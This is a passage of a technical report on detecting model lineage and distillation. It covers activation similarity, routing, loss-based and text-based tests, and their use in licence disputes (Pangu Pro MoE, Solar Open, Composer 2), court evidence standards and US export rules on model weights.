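The paper doesn't report how similar Llama 2 was to the teachers OpenLLaMA and MPT before the distillation, but the published scores narrow this to a small range. CKA is the cosine between two tables of text similarities, so each score corresponds to an angle. FuseLLM is 1.6 degrees from Llama 2 and 47.8 degrees from OpenLLaMA, so Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA must be between 46.2 and 49.4 degrees apart, a score of 0.65 to 0.69. The same calculation gives 0.60 to 0.64 for Llama 2 and MPT. If all three scores come from the same texts and layer, distillation raised FuseLLM's similarity to either teacher by about 0.02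 at most, and may have lowered it.

These implied scores are surprisingly high for Llama 2, which averaged only 0.24 with unrelated models in REEF's main test. The conditions may have differed, in which case the calculation doesn't hold. But even then, the two scores wouldn't be good evidence of inheritance, because there would be no score from before the distillation to compare them with. Scores of this size are also unremarkable, since unrelated models averaged 0.73 under REEF in the seven-family comparison in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*.

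The score also depends heavily on the layer. *Latent-MOPD* (2026) compares a small Qwen-based student with its future teachers before any distillation. With teachers from another family, CKA was about 0.12 at block 13, high from block 21 to block 27, and between 0.54 and 0.64 at the final block. An examiner who saw only the distilled student's later layers could easily attribute this similarity to distillation. Shared training data can also make independently trained models similar.

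A better design measures the same student before and after distillation. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) does this for a Llama 3.2-3B student and a Qwen-based teacher. Both models read 128 of the teacher's reasoning traces, the text a model writes to work through a problem before answering. After distillation, the two models agreed more closely on which sentences received the most attention. This is some evidence that the student became more like the teacher internally. However, training on any model's reasoning might teach a student to attend to the same key sentences, so the evidence would be stronger with a comparison to a second student distilled from a different teacher.

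### Expert routing

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Leave It to the Experts*, propose that student models inherit their teachers' routing patterns. They measure how often the router picks each expert for each subject, and how often it picks each pair of experts together. Experts are numbered arbitrarily, so they renumber one model's experts to match the other's as closely as possible before measuring the distance between the two models' routing patterns.

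One study tested whether a student model's routing can reveal that it was distilled from a particular teacher. It used pairs of students trained from OLMoE-1B-7B on nine datasets, and the method had to identify which student in each pair had learned from DeepSeek-R1. Because R1 was treated as a closed model, a proxy, Moonlight-16B-A3B, was trained on R1's answers to 280 prompts, and the students' routing was compared with the proxy's.

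The distilled student was closer to the proxy in eight of the nine pairs, or 89 per cent. The reported accuracy of 94 per cent is an average over four subject groups of unequal size. The best competing method, which uses only the style of the text, got seven pairs right.

Li and colleagues then treated the students as closed models too and trained a Moonlight proxy for each. The method had less access to the students but still got all nine pairs right. The gaps were also wider, with distilled students up to 62 per cent closer to the teacher's proxy than their counterparts, compared with at most 20 per cent before.

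This improvement suggests that the method mainly detects similar text. The proxies start from the same Moonlight weights and learn only from other models' answers, so they can't pick up any internal structure that leaves no trace in those answers. Neither experiment used R1's own routing. The experiments also included no students of other teachers, so the method may be detecting training on long reasoning in general rather than on R1's reasoning.

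A stronger experiment would train two copies of one model on answers to the same prompts, with each copy learning from a different open teacher. Researchers could then check whether each copy's internal activity becomes more like its own teacher's. Until someone does this, a moderately high activation score is weak evidence of distillation.

An accused developer may also claim that distillation explains a match. That is plausible if the match is a CKA score of 0.7, but not if thousands of hidden units are in the same order in both models, because the teacher's answers contain no information about that order. The developer would instead have to show that the two models share an ancestor.

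### Comparing a suspect with its own earlier checkpoint

Other methods ignore internal structure and look for traces of the teacher's text. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) tries to identify a student's teacher from a list, and finds that simple measures of output similarity are not enough. One difficulty is that some models write text that almost any model can predict easily.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, allow for this by comparing the suspect with an earlier checkpoint of itself, ideally from just before the distillation. (The "reference" in their title is this checkpoint, not the model whose owner alleges copying.)

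1. The examiner sends the same prompts to every candidate teacher.
2. The examiner measures how well the suspect predicts each answer. The loss is the average of −log p over the answer's tokens, where p is the probability the suspect gives each token, so a lower loss means better prediction.
3. The examiner repeats this with the earlier checkpoint.
4. The score is the earlier checkpoint's loss minus the suspect's loss. The candidate with the highest average score is the most likely teacher.

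Suppose there are two candidates, A and B:

| | A's answers | B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the earlier checkpoint | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Loss of the suspect | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Improvement | 0.6 | 0.1 |

A is the more likely teacher, because the suspect model's predictions of A's answers improved far more during the training in question than its predictions of B's. The suspect predicts B's answers better, but it already did so before that training.

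Rawat and colleagues distilled four small models from three teachers, using two sets of prompts, and kept the 19 students that had improved. They cut every teacher's answers to 2,048 tokens so that length wouldn't reveal the source, and tested with prompts that the students hadn't trained on. Given four candidate teachers, the method identified the right one for all 19 students. Raw loss, without the earlier checkpoint, didn't identify the right teacher for any student of Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B. The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates for seven public models distilled from it.

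Choosing the best candidate always names a teacher, even if the true one isn't on the list. Rawat and colleagues therefore report distillation only if the winner beats the runner-up by a set margin on both sets of prompts. This stricter test detected 13 of the 19 students. It found all 12 students of the two reasoning teachers, but only one of the seven taught by Llama 3.3-70B, which doesn't write out long reasoning.

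They then removed the true teacher from the list. The test produced no false positives when they had set the margin using other students of the same teacher. When they had set it without any of that teacher's students, the test wrongly flagged a candidate in five of 19 cases. A dispute over a newly released model would look more like the second situation.

The method also requires access to the teacher's reasoning. When the examiner had only R1's final answers, accuracy on the seven public models fell from 100 per cent to zero. Many commercial services show only answers or summaries, although the teacher's owner could supply the full reasoning.

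### Finding the right checkpoint, or doing without one

Comparing weights can help with this method by showing which model the suspect started from, but the suspect's closest relative may be the wrong earlier checkpoint to use. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 public models that other developers had built on two models distilled from R1. On maths prompts, the method of Rawat and colleagues identified R1 as the teacher for all 12 when the earlier checkpoints were the original Qwen bases. It identified R1 for only three when they were the already distilled parents, because the comparison then measured only the later training.

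The result also depends on the kind of prompt. Even with the correct checkpoints, the method identified R1 for none of the 12 on one set of conversation prompts and for four on another.

Jang and colleagues' method, SCOUT, needs only text. It replaces each word with its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five tags. It then compares the suspect's sequences with each candidate's, adjusting for how similar the candidates are to one another. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all 12 models on both maths sets and both conversation sets. In a separate test on 38 newly distilled students, it detected 33 and made no false attributions when the true teacher was missing from the candidates.

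The 12 successes are not fully independent, because all the models descend from two students of one teacher. Accuracy also fell sharply when the list of candidates included close relatives of the teacher. In other tests, further fine-tuning made the original teacher impossible to identify, so a failure to find a teacher doesn't show that there was none.

### Building test inputs from the student's weights

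If the student's weights are public but the teacher is available only through a service, the examiner can use the weights to choose the test inputs. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, train a generator to produce images that the student classifies with high confidence. They send these images to each candidate teacher and choose the one whose output probabilities are closest to the student's. For image-generating models, they give the student and teacher an empty prompt and compare the results.

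| Task | Guessing | Accuracy with one input | Accuracy with 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying small images (CIFAR-10) | 25% | 62% | 87% |
| Classifying photographs (ImageNet) | 33% | 47% | 75% |
| Generating pictures from text | 33% | 89% | 100% |

Shi and colleagues also tried a yes-or-no version on 30 pairs of image generators. With 50 inputs, it was right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for always answering "no".

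The method becomes unreliable when imitating the teacher makes up less than half of the training objective, because the student's outputs could then be as close to an unrelated model's as to the teacher's.

Shi and colleagues did not test language models. Their image generator relies on statistics about training data that many image classifiers store but language models generally don't, so an examiner would need another way to generate text. The comparison also uses the full probabilities, which most services don't disclose.

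### Calculating a p-value for distillation

Chen and Du train comparison models to estimate how often an undistilled model would look distilled. They trained 50 copies of Llama 3.2-3B on the reasoning of the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, and another 50 on reference answers to the same questions. For each of 500 questions, the test calculates whether the suspect model predicts the teacher's reasoning more like the first group or the second, then adds up the results.

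A single question gave only weak evidence, but the total across questions separated the two groups perfectly. With 50 undistilled comparison models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. Reaching 0.001 would take 999 comparison models, which would be very expensive for a large model.

A low p-value here rules out only training on reference answers, because the undistilled models learned from those rather than from another model's reasoning. A student of a different reasoning model might also score higher than all 50, so the p-value does not firmly identify the teacher. The examiner could check this by training a third group on a different teacher's reasoning.

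The test also assumes that the examiner knows some of the questions used in the distillation, for example from the teacher's query logs, and can train the comparison models the same way the suspect model was trained.

A developer can make distillation easier to prove by adding a watermark to the teacher's answers. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports detecting 96 to 100 per cent of students of watermarked teachers at a p-value cut-off of 0.05. At a cut-off of 0.001, it detected 45 per cent in a test across 24 student designs. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of sentence structures that the teacher favours on one subject, such as medical diagnosis, as the mark. A student showed this mark even when only 5 per cent of its training data came from that subject. Neither method helps with answers that a rival collected before the developer added the mark.

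### One suspect and two possible teachers

Suppose the suspect in the earlier example is an open 7-billion-weight model, and the examiner also has the weights of A and B. The owner of A has logs of the accused developer's queries, but the owner of B has none. The results below are invented.

| Test | A | B | What the examiner can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching hidden units | p = 0.41 | p = 0.68 | No sign of copied weights; distillation remains possible |
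| CKA on activations | 0.74 | 0.71 | Little, without the earlier checkpoint's scores |
| Improvement over the earlier checkpoint | 0.6 | 0.1 | Later training favoured text like A's |
| Part-of-speech patterns | Closest | Less close | The suspect writes more like A |
| Comparison models | p = 0.02 | No logs | The suspect predicts A's reasoning better than models trained on reference answers do |

The last three tests all point to A, but they aren't independent, because each depends on the suspect having learned text like A's. If the true teacher were a third model that writes like A, all three tests could wrongly point to A. Adding models closely related to A to the candidates would show how precisely the tests can identify the teacher.

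If the hidden units had matched B's with a p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁰, the text tests could still be right about A. The most likely explanation would be that the developer took B's weights, or those of a close relative, and trained them on text from A. A's owner could then complain of distillation, and B's owner of copied weights.

### Text that arrives indirectly

A suspect can learn A's style even if its developer never queried A. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) traced the documented models and datasets behind four language-model releases. They found 1,060 dependencies, in chains of up to eight steps, including some the developers had not known about. For example, the fine-tuning data of the research model DR Tulu derives partly from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, through another project called ScholarQA. These figures are a lower bound because they cover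 only what developers disclosed.

Web pages written by AI models are even harder to trace. Comparing the suspect with an earlier checkpoint helps, because what both versions learned from the same web text largely cancels out. But if the developer later trained the suspect on newer web pages, many of them generated by A, the suspect could get better at predicting A's answers, just as a deliberately distilled student would.

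Contamination may not take much text. In an experiment by Rawat and colleagues, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. Those examples all came from the teacher, though, and the same number would have far less effect among billions of ordinary web pages. An examiner could check for this kind of contamination by testing other models trained on web text from the same period whose developers are known not to have used A. If those models also improved on A's answers, the suspect's improvement would be much weaker evidence of distillation.

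A teacher model may itself have been distilled from another model. Rawat and colleagues compared Alibaba's QwQ-32B, released in March 2025, with its November 2024 preview. DeepSeek-R1, released between the two, was clearly the most likely teacher. But when they tested R1, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview both ranked near the top as possible teachers. QwQ-32B could therefore have acquired some of o1's behavior through R1, and R1 could have learned from an earlier QwQ. They describe these results as preliminary.

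They also looked for o1's unusually frequent use of special characters. They measured how much a model's loss on o1's answers rose, relative to an earlier checkpoint, when plain codes replaced these characters. This gap was 0.057 to 0.073 for four students known to have learned from o1, and 0.937 for R1. R1's gap probably has other causes too, because its "earlier checkpoint" was a much smaller and older DeepSeek model. The gap for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.83 to 0.32 when they replaced GPT-2 XL with a closer relative as the checkpoint.

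Paraphrasing the training text makes its source even harder to identify. If one model writes the text and another paraphrases it, Rawat and colleagues don't know which model their method would identify as the source. Chen and Du found that students trained on paraphrased reasoning still scored above all 20 undistilled comparison models, even when a Mistral model did the paraphrasing. Some of the original teacher's influence evidently survived, but they did not test whether the Mistral model would also have looked like a teacher.

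Query logs can show that a developer collected answers directly from A. If the developer used a public dataset or an intermediate model, A's owner would have no record of it, and the examiner would need the developer's own training data to establish where the text came from.

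## Using lineage evidence in licence disputes

To show that a developer breached a licence, the owner of the reference model has to establish where the developer's weights or training text came from and point to a condition that the developer ignored. Evidence of origin isn't enough by itself because many licences allow copying on conditions. Some conditions apply only to copied weights, while others also cover training on a model's outputs.

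### What licences require of descendants

Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone may modify the weights, sell the result and name it as they like. Anyone who redistributes the model, changed or not, must include the licence, keep the existing copyright notices and mark the files they changed. The licence doesn't limit how people use the model, and it doesn't cover models trained on its outputs.

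Meta's Llama licences impose more conditions. The Llama 3 licence requires derivative models to include "Llama 3" in their names, as Wu, Zhao and Wang (2025) note in *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification*. Developers must also credit Llama publicly and follow Meta's list of prohibited uses. Companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model need a separate licence.

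Meta's Llama 3 licence of April 2024 bars developers from using the model's outputs to improve any large language model other than Llama 3 and its derivatives. The Llama 3.1 licence, issued three months later, allows this but requires developers who distribute the resulting models to give them names beginning with "Llama".

| Rule | Models built from the weights | Other models trained on the outputs |
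|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0: include the licence and notices | Covered | Not covered |
| Llama 3: don't improve other language models | Exempt | Covered |
| Llama 3.1: begin the name with "Llama" | Covered | Covered |
| EU rule on modified models | Covered if the modification is large | Not covered |

A match between hidden units can help enforce licence terms on copied weights, but not terms on outputs. Those require evidence of distillation, which is weaker. It is also legally uncertain whether Meta's licence binds a developer who found Llama's answers in a public dataset, because they may never have accepted it.

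A missing credit is weak evidence of concealment, because poor documentation is common. Wu and colleagues cite a finding that only 37 per cent of publicly released models gave any licence information in July 2024. To help check compliance, they built a fingerprint that sorts models into families by how their gradients respond to noise. It put 94 per cent of 58 models in the right family and misplaced three or four. That is accurate enough to decide which models to examine more closely, but not to accuse anyone.

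### When a modifier becomes a provider

Lineage can also affect a developer's duties under the European Union's AI Act, which requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it and publish a summary of its training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider too if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. A modifier who can't find out the original figure instead uses a third of a fixed threshold, which is 10²³ operations for most general-purpose models and 10²⁵ for those the Act treats as posing systemic risk. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

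CodeLlama's further training used 500 billion tokens, a quarter of the 2 trillion that Meta used for Llama 2. An outside developer who did the same amount of further training on a model of the same size would fall short of the one-third threshold.

A fingerprint can show that a developer started from someone else's weights, but a regulator needs training logs to find out how much computing power the developer then used. The rule doesn't apply to distillation into a new, randomly initialised model, because the developer hasn't modified the teacher. That developer is the provider of the new model if the model is large enough for the Act to cover.

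### The accusation against Pangu Pro MoE

On 30 June 2025, Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) on GitHub. The paper accuses Huawei of building Pangu Pro MoE by "upcycling" Qwen2.5-14B, which means copying an ordinary model's weights into a larger mixture-of-experts model and training the result further.

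Their method uses very little of the information in the weights:

1. In each layer, they take the four weight tables of the attention step (query, key, value and output).
2. They calculate the standard deviation of the numbers in each table, which measures how spread out they are.
3. This gives one curve per type of table, with one point per layer.
4. They correlate each curve with the matching curve from the other model. If the models differ in depth, they first stretch the shorter curve.

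The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B averaged 0.927, with 0.867 for the query tables, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves for the two models' MLPs were also very similar. As a check, Yoon and colleagues plotted models with documented parents. One was Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller Qwen model, and its curves still resembled its parent's.

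The accusers also found the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's published code, according to *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's* (zhangxinyue, 2025).

### Huawei's reply and the criticism of the method

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab responded on 5 July. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes its denial that Pangu came from "incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab said it had trained Pangu from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips, but acknowledged using other developers' code. Zhang's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* (2025), a report for the news service Yicai, quotes the lab as saying that some basic components included "portions of open-source code from other open-source LLMs", with the copyright notices left in place.

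That reply addresses the copyright line but not the correlation. Apache 2.0 requires developers who reuse code to keep such notices, so we would expect the line whether Huawei copied Qwen's code and trained its own weights or copied both the code and the weights.

Commenters on Chinese developer forums objected, with good reason, that standard deviations can't establish that two models are related. Shuffling all the numbers in a weight matrix breaks the model but leaves their standard deviation unchanged. Comparing standard deviations therefore discards the order of the hidden units, which is the evidence that independent training is least likely to reproduce.

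Smooth curves also correlate easily. Suppose the standard deviations in four layers of one model are 10, 12, 14 and 16, and those in another are 20, 22, 25 and 27. The correlation is 0.997, although the two models share only a tendency for the values to rise with depth. If many developers' training methods produce similar trends, unrelated models will often score high.

The paper's own results are another reason for caution. Pairs within the Qwen family scored between 0.4 and 0.9, and the paper doesn't establish which of them share weights. Pangu's 0.927 is only slightly above the top of that range. The paper gives no false-match rate, and it puts Pangu's training at 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another.

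HonestAGI's analysis soon disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* notes that the Wayback Machine kept a copy. The 0.927 figure alone was enough to justify investigating the accusation, but far from enough to prove it.

### A stronger test of the same two models

*Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Ruichong Zhang, August 2025) compared Pangu and Qwen with a method that uses the order of the coordinates. Like AWM, it starts from the lists of numbers that the two models store for the tokens they share. It finds the rotation that best turns one model's lists into the other's, then finds the reordering of coordinates closest to that rotation. The number c measures how well the rotation and the reordering agree, and it equals the number of coordinates, n, if the match is perfect.

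Unrelated models should produce a random rotation, with c close to zero before the search for the best reordering. The method's limit on the p-value is roughly

p ≤ n! × e^(−c²/2)

The factor n! accounts for the search over every possible reordering. For example, with 896 coordinates and c = 325.9, the second factor is about 10⁻²³⁰⁶³ and n! is about 10²²⁵⁸, so p is at most about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁵.

One experiment bears directly on Pangu, whose tokenizer differs from Qwen's. Ruichong Zhang deleted the token embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained new ones for a different tokenizer. After 1.6 billion tokens of training, the test found no significant match with the original. After 4.8 billion, it paired all 896 coordinates correctly. Training the new embeddings to work with the remaining weights had evidently restored the old arrangement of coordinates, so changing the tokenizer doesn't hide a copy for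 long.

For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the p-value was below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, and Ruichong Zhang concludes that one model reused the other's weights. The exact exponent isn't reliable, because the proof that unrelated models give a random rotation assumes that one of the two sets of token lists still has its random starting values, and training could change them. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number. In a control experiment with two seeds and two datasets, only models that shared a seed matched. The method also separated every related pair from every unrelated one on LeaFBench, a benchmark built by Shao and colleagues.

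This is far better evidence of copied weights than the correlation of 0.927. Both companies published their weights, and the calculation takes less than an hour on one PC, so others can check it. The test can't show which model came first, so Ruichong Zhang relies on the release dates. Qwen2.5 appeared in September 2024, nine months before Pangu.

Huawei has not withdrawn its denial, so no admission has settled the dispute. DIGITIMES's *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy* reports that the departure of the lab's director, Wang Yunhe, drew attention to the dispute again in 2026. The article also mentions anonymous posts, apparently from inside Huawei, which alleged that the company had continued training competitors' models. These posts are weak evidence unless someone can confirm who wrote them.

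Even if Huawei started from Qwen's weights, Apache 2.0 allowed that. The breach would be failing to include the licence and notices with the weights. The more damaging finding for Huawei would be that its claim to have trained the model from scratch was false.

### Solar Open and the training records

A similar accusation in South Korea ended much faster. On 1 January 2026, Ko Seok-hyun, who runs an AI startup, claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko had found 96.8 per cent similarity between parts of the two models' LayerNorm weights, the learned scales that a model applies to each coordinate between steps. Upstage was competing in a government programme that required teams to train their models from scratch, so deriving the model from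 GLM would have broken the programme's rules even if GLM's licence allowed it.

High cosine similarity between LayerNorm weights can be misleading, because the scales are usually positive and often close to one another. For example, the scales (1.0, 1.2, 0.8) in one model and (0.9, 1.0, 1.2) in another have a cosine similarity of 0.97. After we subtract each list's mean, the correlation is −0.65, so larger scales in one model tend to match smaller ones in the other.

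The repository *solar vs glm* reports correlations of about 1.0 between GLM and its known derivative INTELLECT, and about 0.02 for an independent model, Phi. It still concludes that LayerNorm weights alone are not enough to decide whether one model derives from another.

Upstage held a public verification session on 2 January and disclosed the model's entire training record. Because the dispute was about how training began, the record addressed it more directly than another similarity score would have. The accusation also led people to examine Upstage's code. Digital Today reports that the company had used parts of an open-source codebase to run the model and corrected its licence notice. As with Pangu, whether the company had reused code was a separate question from whether it had reused weights.

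### Composer 2 and an admission

In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, launched its Composer 2 model without naming the model it was built on. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company for an explanation. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Co-founder Aman Sanger, quoted by Dataconomy, called leaving Kimi out of the announcement "a miss".

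File details raised the question and the admission settled it.

A fingerprint would not have shown whether Cursor had permission to build on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) also reports that the commercial licence ran through Fireworks. People criticised Cursor's lack of disclosure. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* identifies the next version, Composer 2.5, as another Kimi K2.5 derivative.

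Cursor also said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base model. If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much as Moonshot's, well above the EU's threshold of one third. Cursor would therefore count as the provider of the modified model for any version it sells in the EU.

The plagiarism case over Llama3-V relied instead on an unusual skill, the ability to read rare oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing. Ruichong Zhang describes how MiniCPM's developers could test the suspect model on these inscriptions. Few models can read them, so correct answers suggested a link to MiniCPM.

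| Dispute | First public evidence | Strongest evidence | Did the developer accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Pro MoE | Spread of attention weights, copyright line | Matching of token lists | No |
| Solar Open 100B | Similar LayerNorm weights | Training records, which supported Upstage | Upstage denied derivation |
| Composer 2 | References to Kimi | Admission by Cursor | Yes |

Activation evidence did not decide any of these disputes. People compared public weights directly, and only the company could record activations from a model whose weights were secret.

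### What a court would ask of an expert

Activation evidence could matter more in court, where a judge can order access to the model, but it would have to meet a higher standard than a post on GitHub. Courts assess experts differently. US federal judges commonly use the factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case. They consider whether others can test the method and have done so, whether it has passed peer review, what its error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. Under the current federal rule, the side that calls the expert must show that the expert more likely than not used a reliable method and applied it reliably.

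The error rate is the hardest of these for most activation methods:

| Method | Unrelated pairs wrongly matched at a cut-off of 0.5 | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| REEF | 0 of 33 with Llama 2 as the reference; 672 of 672 with seven other families | Developers of competing methods |
| Functional Network Fingerprint | 0 of 6 | Its developers |
| TrFP | 0 of 672, from only seven families | Its developers |

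Peer review and frequent citation don't make a method reliable enough for court, as REEF shows. It has passed peer review and has had more outside testing than the other two methods, but much of that testing counts against it. Ruichong Zhang also reports a false match by REEF. An expert who used REEF would have to measure its error rate for the reference model in the case, because the rate varies between reference models.

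Matching hidden units by their activations has an advantage because an expert can calculate the false-match rate if the suspect model's units are still in their original order. If the units have been reordered, the expert should present the results alongside controls.

Under REEF, the choice of texts alone can make unrelated models look like copies, so a published formula isn't enough to control how an expert uses a method. The expert should therefore write down the protocol beforehand so that the other side's expert can reproduce the result.

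The wording of the expert's conclusion also matters. Bin Adil and Aamir designed their tool to report that a model's weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from X", and never to make an accusation. They describe false matches as a defamation risk. This wording would suit a weak match but understate a strong one, since almost any result is consistent with derivation to some degree. An expert would help the court more by stating how often related models produce such a result and how often independent models do. Other witnesses would need to address whether the developer had permission.

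### Preserving evidence and getting access

The Pangu analysis shows how quickly evidence can disappear from a public site. An owner who suspects copying should download the suspect model straight away, record the date and source, and hash every file. For an activation test, the expert should also keep the exact texts, tokenizer, software versions and recorded activations. Otherwise, if the other side gets a different score, it can't tell whether the cause is an error, a changed file or a different setting.

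If the accused company keeps its weights secret, the best evidence is on its own machines, but a court is unlikely to order access on suspicion alone. In the US, a claim generally has to set out plausible facts before the parties exchange evidence. At this stage, weak clues such as references to another model, an odd shared skill or logs of mass queries may justify a closer look, even though none would prove copying.

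A US court can then order the company to produce files or allow an inspection. It can also protect trade secrets, for example by letting only outside experts see the weights, on a computer with no internet connection. As a possible compromise, the company could run the expert's texts on its own servers and hand over only the recorded activations, or even just the table of similarities between texts that CKA needs. But the expert can check less when the company hands over less. The expert can't tell from a table of similarities whether the hidden units match, and would still have to confirm that the company ran the right model.

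The order should cover training records as well as the finished model. The owner should have to produce the same records for the reference model, since the accused may claim that the owner copied their model. Both sides have a reason to keep these records once they expect a lawsuit, because US courts can penalise a party that fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence.

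## Using lineage evidence in export control and incident attribution

An export regulator may want to trace weights to find out whether a foreign company holds a model that nobody was allowed to send it, and police may want to know which model a criminal was running.

### US export rules on weights

For a time, the US had an export control specifically for AI weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a Commerce Department rule published on 15 January, added entry 4E091 to the list of items that may need an export licence. The entry covered the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. This gives about 8 × 10²³ for Llama 2-70B, less than a hundredth of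 the threshold. Exporters could expect licences for 18 allied destinations, such as Japan and Germany, and refusals for the rest.

The entry did not cover published weights. It also did not cover weights made by training published weights further, if the extra training took no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or a higher limit that would rise with the best open models. Closed models weaker than the best open one were exempt too, because a hostile buyer could download the open one instead. The entry did cover some foreign models trained abroad on advanced chips subject to US controls. Fine-tuning or compressing such a model on other chips would not have exempted it.

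The Commerce Department never enforced any of this. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, it announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to withdraw it. The Government Accountability Office's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) noted that the rule was still legally in effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded it on 19 November 2026. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists 4E091 among the provisions removed.

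As of December 2026, the US control list has no entry for AI weights. Broader restrictions on embargoed countries, named buyers and weapons uses could still apply to secret weights, and someone who steals them may break hacking and trade secret laws.

The November rule focuses on computing power instead. Among other things, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Lineage tests are little help here, because a model's weights don't reveal which data centre produced them.

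### What a match could show a regulator

Suppose a US lab keeps a model, S, secret, and a foreign company publishes a model, F. The lab compares the two models' hidden units and gets a p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁰. This would be strong evidence that F contains weights from S. Under the 2025 rule, the lab would still have needed its training records to show that S had crossed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, since a lineage test doesn't measure how much computation was used in training.

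The match would not show how the foreign company got the weights. A hacker might have stolen them, an employee might have carried them out, a data centre abroad that held them lawfully might have passed them on, or the company might have bought them from someone who claimed to own them. F's weights could be identical in all these cases, so the regulator would need access logs, contracts and witnesses to establish which one happened.

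A lineage test can sometimes narrow down the date, though. If the lab saved dated checkpoints of S and F is clearly closest to the one from 3 March, the weights probably left the lab on or after that day. They must also have left before the foreign company released F. Altaf's comparison of OLMo models, which traced a fine-tuned release to a checkpoint in a separate branch, suggests that this kind of matching is feasible. The date could matter a great deal, because the legal status of such an export has changed several times:

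| When the weights left the US | Status of a closed model above the threshold |
|---|---|
| Before 13 January 2025 | No entry for weights |
| 13 January to 14 May 2025 | Entry in effect, but exporters did not yet have to comply |
| 15 May 2025 to 18 November 2026 | Entry in effect, but not enforced |
| From 19 November 2026 | No entry for weights |

Before the November withdrawal, the law firm Pillsbury warned that exports made while the rule was unenforced might carry some legal risk, because the government has five years to bring a case. That risk now looks small, but it may remain for exports made before the withdrawal.

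A company accused of sending controlled weights abroad could also have used lineage evidence to show that its model descended from published ones, and then used its training logs to show that the extra training stayed below the limit.

Training a foreign student model on a US teacher model's outputs would not by itself have fallen under the entry, because the student's developer receives text, not the teacher's weights, and the 2025 rule placed no new restrictions on online access to models. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes the government's long-held position that foreigners who use software on a US server, without downloading it or receiving any code, have not received an export. The November rule narrows that position for computing power.

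### Published suspects and suspects behind an interface

In the example, the foreign company published F, so the US lab could test it without asking anyone. It would be much harder to investigate if the company offered F only as an online service. Who can run a lineage test depends on which weights are public:

| | Suspect's weights are public | Suspect is available only through an interface |
|---|---|---|
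| Reference weights are public | Anyone can compare the two | The suspect's developer has to cooperate, or a government has to compel access |
| Reference weights are secret | The owner can compare them privately, but others can't check the result | Both sides have to provide access |

Export controls on weights mainly concern secret reference models, so outsiders can rarely check a claimed match. In the Pangu dispute, anyone could repeat the calculation because both companies had published their weights. If a US lab announced a match between its secret model and a Chinese one, the public would have to trust the lab or a third party that had examined both.

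A thief who knows that a model's activations can reveal its lineage has a good reason not to publish the weights. A government that steals weights for its own use may not even offer an interface, in which case investigators can't test the model until someone leaks or seizes a copy.

### Anthropic's accusations in February 2026

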